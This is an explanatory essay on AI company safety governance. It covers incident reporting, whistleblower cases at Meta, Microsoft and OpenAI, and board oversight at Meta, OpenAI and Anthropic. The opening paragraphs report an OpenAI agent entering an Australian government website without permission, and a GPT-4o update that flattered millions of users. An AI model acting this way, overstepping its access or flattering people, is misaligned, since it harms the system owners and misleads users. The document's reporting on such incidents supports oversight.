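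Another case shows the risk of leaving disclosure to the company. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that held health spending statistics. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a department's general address, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long". The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI said it had found the activity in a review and that its models "took actions we did not intend". It is unclear how long OpenAI had known before it told the government.

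That uncertainty points to a limit of mandatory reporting. The reporting period normally starts when the company discovers the incident, so a deadline doesn't speed up discovery. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days after its first alert, well within California's 15-day limit. A reporting law would have made more difference in late May, but only if it covered early warnings and the people who saw them knew they had to report them.

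A reporting duty can discourage monitoring, because a company only has to report the problems it finds. Regulators can reduce this problem by setting minimum standards for monitoring and by treating prompt reports leniently. Similarly, US pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which should make companies more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acted on the reports.

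Companies also worry about paperwork and about giving attackers useful details. OpenAI nevertheless asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the state published recommendations to widen incident reporting and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). METR wants developers to log every incident and wants independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

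The case for wider reporting is strong, mainly because a first notice takes little work and the Hugging Face breach has shown that the current definition misses important events. The triggers should be events that staff can recognise on the day they happen, such as a model entering someone else's computer system without permission, or a company withdrawing a release because it was unsafe. The second trigger would also cover consumer products. SB 53 was not yet law when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, which had flattered millions of people for four days, but the law's definition of a critical incident would almost certainly have excluded it.

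## Raising concerns and whistleblowing

Suppose a safety specialist warns that letting strangers message teenagers would help groomers, and the product team launches the feature anyway. She can drop the matter or take it to a more senior manager, an internal hotline, the board, a regulator, a legislature or the press. People further from the product are freer to act on her warning, but they know less about the product, and she usually puts her job at greater risk by talking to them.

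### Managers and internal channels

A specialist can raise a concern with her manager, who can often get a feature changed within days. She risks little if the manager agrees, but if the manager disagrees, she has annoyed the person who writes her performance review. A poor rating six months later might be retaliation or deserved, and she will struggle to prove which.

Many companies run a hotline or web form that sends concerns to lawyers or compliance staff. US law requires publicly traded companies to have a confidential channel for complaints about accounting, but has no general equivalent for product safety. Anonymity protects people less than it seems to. If only four people saw a test result, a complaint about it must have come from one of them.

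According to a June 2024 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, spent years raising concerns within the company about a weakness he found in 2016. The weakness was in software that let employees log in once to use many programs. An attacker who had already broken into an organisation's servers could forge credentials and pose as a legitimate user in its cloud services, leaving little trace. Harris told the Microsoft Security Response Center, which assesses reports of flaws. It decided that the problem didn't need an urgent fix because an attacker would have to break in first.

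Harris then suggested telling customers to turn off the single login. He said product managers objected that a warning would alert hackers and could endanger Microsoft's bid for a large government contract. He warned a few customers himself and left the company in August 2020. That December, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had broken into US government agencies, partly by using this weakness.

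Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was its highest priority, and that its assessment had been reviewed several times and matched the industry consensus. The technical part of Harris's account is well supported, since outside researchers published the same method of attack in 2017. His account of the commercial motive is less certain because it relies largely on his memory of conversations, and he now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike. But nobody outside the product group seems to have been responsible for hearing his appeal.

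Arturo Béjar had much better access to senior executives. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives about his survey of teenagers' bad experiences on Instagram, and about unwanted sexual advances that his daughter had received. Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, met him, but Béjar says Zuckerberg never replied. His contract ended soon afterwards, and in 2023 he took his findings to *The Wall Street Journal* and the Senate. Meta responded that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families, but Béjar's complaint was that it didn't measure whether teenagers had fewer bad experiences.

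### The board

Directors can overrule the chief executive, but few employees can contact them without the executives finding out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent some of its directors a memo criticising the company's security. He says the human resources department then gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. He says the leak in question was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

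OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his dismissal. thezvi points out in *OpenAI #8* that the details come from Aschenbrenner. The case shows how a company can punish a disclosure to outsiders while denying that it minds internal criticism, and how hard it is to tell from outside whether the disclosure or the criticism caused a dismissal.

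California's AI safety law, SB 53, tries to give some employees a safer way to reach directors. Since January 2026, large developers of the most advanced models have had to give staff who handle critical safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors may still do nothing, but it will be harder for them to claim they were unaware of the concerns.

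### Regulators

A company has more reason to listen to a regulator, which can demand documents and impose fines, but employees have difficulty finding one whose rules cover the danger. When Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021, she filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors. Her lawyers had to argue that Facebook misled shareholders about harms to users, because the SEC's rules did not cover the harms themselves.

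The SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer and can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules. A later law, Dodd-Frank, offers double back pay to employees who suffer retaliation, but since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling it has protected only those who have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports internally first, as most companies ask, can lose that protection.

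Attaullah Baig, who joined Meta's WhatsApp in 2021 to work on security, took almost every formal step to raise his concerns. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), he says he soon found that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were taking over the accounts of 100,000 users a day. After raising this with his managers, he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel in January 2024, alleging that a central team had falsified security reports.

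In November 2024, Baig reported Meta to the SEC, and in December he told Zuckerberg about the report. He also filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, citing poor performance, and he sued in September. Meta called this "a familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance goes public with distorted claims. A spokesman added that Baig was a junior engineering manager, not the head of security. Baig's lawyer sent Bloomberg a press release and emails in which Meta staff used the more senior title. Both sides may be right, since companies often use job titles loosely.

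Baig's suit has not yet led to a ruling on whether WhatsApp was insecure. In March 2026 a judge dismissed it but let him try again. She found that he had not adequately alleged reporting securities fraud, wire fraud or violations of SEC disclosure rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She also found that his security reports didn't concern internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

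By late October 2026, 20 months after his dismissal, Baig had not been reinstated and his case had not gone to trial. He was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta was asking the court to dismiss it permanently. Meta argues that he still hasn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. The short gap between his letter to Zuckerberg and his dismissal is suspicious, but timing alone can't settle the case, because a company may dismiss a poor performer who has also reported it.

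### Legislatures, courts and the press

A Senate committee can publicise an insider's evidence and question Meta about it, but it can't order the company to redesign Instagram. Companies are also wary of publicly punishing a witness. In 2021 a Facebook executive promised senators that the company would not retaliate against Frances Haugen for speaking to them.

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage took their documents to the US Senate and claimed under oath that Meta's lawyers had restricted research on children in virtual reality. Meta called the central claims nonsense and said the documents were selected to create a false narrative. The hearing did not settle the dispute, but both researchers later gave much more detail in response to senators' written questions, and outsiders can now compare their answers with Meta's denials.

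Court testimony can have larger consequences. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports on Béjar's appearance in the states' case that August. Just before the trial, Meta asked the judge to bar a whistleblower, probably Béjar, from testifying, arguing that the states had failed to preserve evidence. She refused, calling the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

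The judge later approved Meta's settlement with 29 states, Law360 reported in *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Béjar's testimony was only part of the states' case, which also drew on Meta's internal documents and other witnesses. But almost five years after emailing Zuckerberg, he had achieved far more as a witness than he did with the email.

Going to the press can create pressure within days, but it gives the employee the least legal protection. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states, where Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are based, ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect leaks to the media. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left the company. She reduced her risk by using lawyers from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid and by giving documents to Congress and the SEC as well as *The Wall Street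 Journal*. She also had money from cryptocurrency investments, so she didn't need another job immediately.

Facebook said Haugen's documents gave a misleading picture of the company, and Zuckerberg called the idea that it puts profit above safety "just not true". Facebook still paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram two weeks after the *Journal* began publishing. State attorneys general announced an investigation that November, which led to the lawsuits that Meta settled in 2026.

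Employees who accept money when they leave may lose the right to speak publicly about the company. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a critical memoir in 2025, and an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. In August 2026 she was still fighting the order in court. Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. A company can reasonably pay to end a dispute with a former employee, but an agreement that covers risks to the public also keeps information from people who were not party to it.

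### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later disclosed Microsoft's Bing test in India, refused although he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

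After the news site Vox reported on the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from their promises. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, since few employees would want to risk their savings.

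In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and an independent expert body. They wanted employees to be free to go public if such a channel didn't exist or failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

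Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for giving few details of what had gone wrong. The criticism is fair, since readers couldn't check a general warning of recklessness. But the letter was mainly about the agreements that made it risky to give details, and the signatories' case for changing those agreements didn't depend on proving that a particular model was dangerous.

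### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI would find it equally hard to prove otherwise, at least without publishing a confidential personnel file.

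A larger dispute began on 1 October, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, the company accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). A week later, the three published an open letter denying misconduct, and each gave a different reason for the dismissal.

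Tomek Korbak dealt with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.

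Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

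Jasmine Wang's case was about an executive's email account, which OpenAI had let her use for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three fired researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not tell reporters which policies the three had broken or what information they had mishandled.

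Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair from what either side has published. All three researchers had called for slower development or highlighted safety concerns on social media in September, but other OpenAI employees may have done the same and kept their jobs. OpenAI also has good reasons to control technical details that could help attackers or rivals. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Joshua Achiam, who left the company in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they chose, but thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information these three had allegedly mishandled.

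OpenAI could give the evidence to an independent lawyer who would publish only a conclusion. It could also write down what staff may tell evaluators and who can approve exceptions. Even if all three dismissals were justified, the remaining researchers don't know what they are allowed to share, so they will probably share less than OpenAI would want. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about safety incidents. That is true of incidents with no outside victim, but it goes a little too far as a general claim, since Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI did.

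### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the *Journal*'s report, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He called the company's culture "broken" and repeated this view to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

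Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products and then fixing the problems that appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom got to consider big changes, which may explain why he didn't stay to change things. These passages appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

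OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening its test environments and monitoring. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the week before, which supports his claim about holding back models. That doesn't fully answer Robinson's complaint about how often the company needs such emergency stops.

Robinson's essay gives the opinion of someone unusually well placed to judge, but it contains less new evidence than Haugen's documents did. His claim about his colleagues' experience is the easiest to check, and OpenAI could rebut it by naming staff who have run safety programmes in aviation or nuclear power. He also concluded that stronger incentives from outside the company are much of the solution. His own career supports this, since he wrote the rules and still felt unable to slow the launches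 down.

### Where legal protection stops

Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of law. A specialist who worries about messages to teenagers usually has no violation to report, because a company can legally launch a feature that its own reviewers consider dangerous. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the company had, for example, deceived investors about the feature. Government employees are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. According to Sayidali and colleagues, New York is the only state whose protections for private-sector workers clearly extend beyond violations of law.

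| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (US) | Employees of public companies | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Lawful but dangerous products |
| SB 53 (California) | Staff who handle critical safety risks at frontier AI developers | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Smaller harms and most other staff |
| Whistleblower directive (EU) | Workers, including contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Dangers that no rule covers |
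| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed, US) | People who work on AI | Breaches of law and substantial, specific dangers | Not in force |

SB 53 protects employees who report lawful dangers only if those dangers are catastrophic, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An engineer who reports that a chatbot is encouraging individual users to harm themselves would probably not be protected, however strong the evidence.

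The EU directive is broader in most respects. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and generally respond within three months. Employees may go directly to a regulator, and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. If a company punishes someone who has made a protected report, it must prove that it had another reason. In a case like Baig's, the burden of proof would fall on the company, which holds the personnel records. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules from August 2026. The extension doesn't cover dangers that those rules overlook, and it probably does little for someone employed in San Francisco.

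Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. By late August, Congress had enacted none of them.

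One objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is vague, so an employee facing dismissal could describe any technical disagreement as a danger. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has used the phrase for decades and that courts have developed its meaning. Some uncertainty would remain, because courts developed it mostly for government workers, who have few trade secrets to protect. But the proposal covers reports to the company and the authorities, which limits the damage a mistaken report can do, and on balance it would close the most important gap.

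However, it would probably not have helped the three OpenAI researchers. METR is a private nonprofit, so sharing information with it is not the same as reporting to the government. Companies increasingly rely on such evaluators, and lawmakers could extend the protection to staff who answer an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope of its work.

### How far to trust insiders' accounts

Employees who speak out tend to be unusually worried or angry, and many, like Haugen, can afford to lose their income. Those who think their company handles safety well seldom call a reporter, and others stay silent because they have signed an agreement or have a mortgage to pay. The number of whistleblowers is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how well a company handles safety. Baig's lawyer said she couldn't think of another company with as many as Meta. But if one employee in 10,000 went public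 each year, a company with 80,000 staff would have eight whistleblowers a year and one with 4,000 would have one every two and a half years, even if both were equally careful.

Insiders who speak publicly mostly describe the arguments they lost. Suppose reviewers object to 200 launches in a year and get 150 of them changed or stopped. The public might hear about three of the other 50 and conclude that nobody listens to reviewers. To correct this impression, the company would have to publish how many objections its reviewers made and what happened to each one.

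Even a genuine document can mislead without its context. One of Haugen's documents was a Facebook slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". As Facebook pointed out, the figure was 32% of only those teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls felt that way, the share of all teenage girls would be about 13%. Facebook added that for each of the 11 other problems on the slide, such as loneliness, more of the girls who struggled with it said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The company's correction is right about the percentage, but it is a weaker defence of the product, because 13% of teenage girls would still be a very large number of people and Facebook's own researchers had written the heading.

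Most insiders know only one part of a company well. After Haugen's Senate testimony, Facebook pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision meeting with top executives and had not worked on some of the subjects she discussed. These limits are good reason to doubt her explanations of executives' decisions, but they matter much less for her claims about what the documents she disclosed contain, since anyone can read them.

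After Robinson's essay, some people online demanded that employees who resign for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold, according to 爱范儿. Disclosure would be useful, although shares give employees a reason to keep quiet as well as the money to resign. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak was his alone. Owning shares or hiring a public relations firm is a reason to check a person's account, but rarely shows that it is false.

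The dispute over OpenAI's exit terms shows how records can support an insider's claim. At first, outsiders had only former employees' word that they could lose their shares if they refused to sign. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back, some with Altman's signature, and OpenAI withdrew the terms. The documents proved that the clause existed, but they were weaker evidence about whether Altman knew of it, because executives sign many documents that they haven't read closely.

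Users from five countries sued Meta in January 2026, relying on unnamed whistleblowers who said employees could read private WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp promises end-to-end encryption, which means only the sender and recipient can read a message. In July Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims but allowed the users to try again. She ruled that they didn't have to name the whistleblowers but had to give facts suggesting "firsthand knowledge or some other reliable basis", as quoted in Courthouse News' *WhatsApp dodges lawsuit over message privacy*.

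The ruling didn't clear Meta. Lin also refused Meta's request for sanctions over the lawsuit, according to National Law Review's *Anonymous and Unsubstantiated* (2026), and The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail* notes that the claims may still be true. A whistleblower could make the claims much easier to test by describing, under oath, which tool displayed the messages, who could use it and on what date. A court could then order Meta to produce the tool's access logs, and an outside engineer could check whether the tool works as described.

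## Oversight by directors and owners

When a chief executive overrides a safety reviewer, the only people inside the company with higher authority are the board of directors and the owners who elect it. Directors have strong legal powers, but they depend on the chief executive for most of their information about the company.

### What a board can do about safety

A board can set limits before any launch, for example by ruling that no product may let unknown adults message children without the board's approval. It appoints the chief executive and decides their pay, so it can tie bonuses to safety, as Microsoft's board did with security. It can meet the head of safety without other executives present, which makes it harder for managers to soften bad news. It can also delay a launch, though directors will rarely want to when the people asking to launch know the product far better than they do.

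Directors need specific information to use these powers well. A list of every launch that went ahead over a reviewer's objection, with the objection in the reviewer's own words, would be much more useful to them than a report that staff completed 98% of safety reviews on time. Directors also need to know about serious incidents, safety limits that executives changed, and planned tests that executives dropped.

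OpenAI's directors apparently lacked basic information about the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, said on a podcast the next year that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that an outside review had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety. His reply did not dispute her account of what the directors knew.

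### Delaware's duty of oversight

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company. This duty of oversight dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware courts now hold that directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, or if they set one up and then deliberately ignore its warnings.

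Shareholders who sue directors over failed oversight have to show bad faith. According to the law firm Goodwin (2019), this means that directors were "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignored clear warnings. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products were linked to three deaths in 2015. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019), a shareholder used the right to inspect company records and based the case on what was missing from them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no procedure for bringing concerns to directors, according to Willkie Farr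 & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019). Managers knew of warning signs, but the minutes contained only good news about food safety.

Blue Bell's directors argued that government inspectors already checked its factories. The court answered that following regulations "does not imply that the board implemented a system" of its own, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports. Directors have to try to create an oversight system, but they may choose what kind.

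In 2021 a Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The board had no committee for aircraft safety from 2011 until April 2019, a month after the second crash, and left managers to decide when to raise the subject. Employees had complained that pressure to build aircraft quickly was making the planes less safe, but the complaints never reached directors, according to LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The judge allowed the oversight claims against the directors to continue but dismissed those against the company's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's insurers soon paid $237.5 million to settle.

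Both rulings came before trial, when a judge assumes that the shareholders' factual allegations are true, so neither found that the directors had broken their duty. Most suits fail even at that stage. The Boeing judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a judgment (Mondaq, 2021). Besides bad faith, shareholders usually have to show that at least half the directors can't fairly decide whether the company should sue, often because those directors would probably be liable themselves.

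A board can defend itself quite easily by creating a safety committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses documenting oversight in a form the company can show shareholders. This advice is sensible, but a committee that meets quarterly and keeps excellent minutes may still never hear about an override.

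Directors' duty of oversight is harder to apply to social media than to food or aircraft. It mainly concerns breaches of the law, and in 2009 a Delaware court refused to extend it to directors of the bank Citigroup who had failed to foresee losses on risky mortgages. A legal feature that makes many teenagers unhappy looks more like a business decision than a failure to catch lawbreaking. A claim against directors would be stronger if they had ignored evidence that the feature broke child-protection laws.

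### The suit over Facebook's privacy failures

In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a Facebook shareholder sued over the company's handling of users' data. Shareholders alleged that directors had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations and had agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission partly to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

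A shareholder privacy suit against Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders was the first suit under the Caremark ruling to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that Zuckerberg and the other leaders agreed to pay $190 million, compared with the $8 billion shareholders initially sought, and that the board agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. A court approved the settlement in April 2026.

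The $190 million settlement went to Meta, because shareholders in such a suit act on the company's behalf. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers would pay it. The amount is about eight hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the users whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained got none of it. The case shows that oversight suits can now reach a courtroom, but directors have little to fear financially if they expect insurers to pay seven years later. The prospect of answering questions under oath may deter them more.

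### Who can reverse the chief executive?

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic give quite different people the power to intervene if the chief executive goes ahead with a launch that the head of safety has refused to approve.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who learns of the override | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Directors, if management tells them | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it |
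| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The safety committee, through reports it receives or requests | The safety committee or the company's board |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders normally elect three | The board, though its right to hear about each case is unclear | The board |

Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of Meta. His special shares carry ten votes each and gave him about 60% of the votes in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Evan Spiegel has similar rights at Snap. Meta's directors could have ordered Zuckerberg to keep the ban on cosmetic surgery filters, but he could then have voted them out. In 2019 a proposal for an independent chair failed even though about two-thirds of the votes from outside investors supported it. Meta doesn't appear to have a public rule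 that guarantees directors will hear about an override, except on privacy, for which the FTC required a special board committee.

OpenAI gives directors more formal power. In February 2025, it told governments that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). When the company restructured that October, California's attorney general secured a broader power for the committee. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), it can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is valuable when a model is dangerous in a way nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds.

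The restructuring also turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit Foundation owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director. In safety and security decisions, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, considers this rule the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained.

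Largely the same people supervise OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, which is a weakness. In 2025 OpenAI said that every member of the nonprofit's board would also sit on the company's board, some only as observers (KPBS, 2025). Delaware required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who would not serve on the company's board, including the safety committee's chair (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine learning professor who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

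Two such directors can raise an alarm, but they can't outvote the others. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's role in the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear. If OpenAI published how often the committee had delayed or questioned a release, outsiders could judge whether it uses its power.

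At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, four of the seven directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. A company owned by the seven founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most founders can't agree, this share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

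The trustees can't reverse a launch themselves. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can choose directors who might stop the launch, but replacing directors takes time. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), but this didn't amount to notice of every disputed release. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that the board and the trust would see certain deployment decisions beforehand, but it has since rewritten the policy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who follows the company's governance, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement for the board to decide on releases.

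The trust also lacks full control over one of the four board seats that give it a majority. When it fills that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. A director protected by employees would form a majority with the founders' three directors. This seems to be why Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

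An empty seat can also change the outcome of a vote. In October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the board had six members. Under the pre-listing rules described in loops, the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a launch and the other three had disagreed, the launch would have gone ahead.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former finance chief of Microsoft. Neither is an AI specialist, though Narasimhan knows how drug companies test dangerous products before selling them. For an override, it matters most whether the head of safety can go to this committee without the chief executive's permission.

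### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had more formal power than those of almost any other company. They controlled the business through the nonprofit, and investors had no vote. On 17 November they dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but he was reinstated within days.

Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Besides their loyalty to Altman, employees had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have let them sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors never gave staff a concrete example of what Altman had done wrong, so they were in effect asking people to risk their savings on trust. Their power to dismiss a chief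 executive didn't enable them to make anyone work for the replacement.

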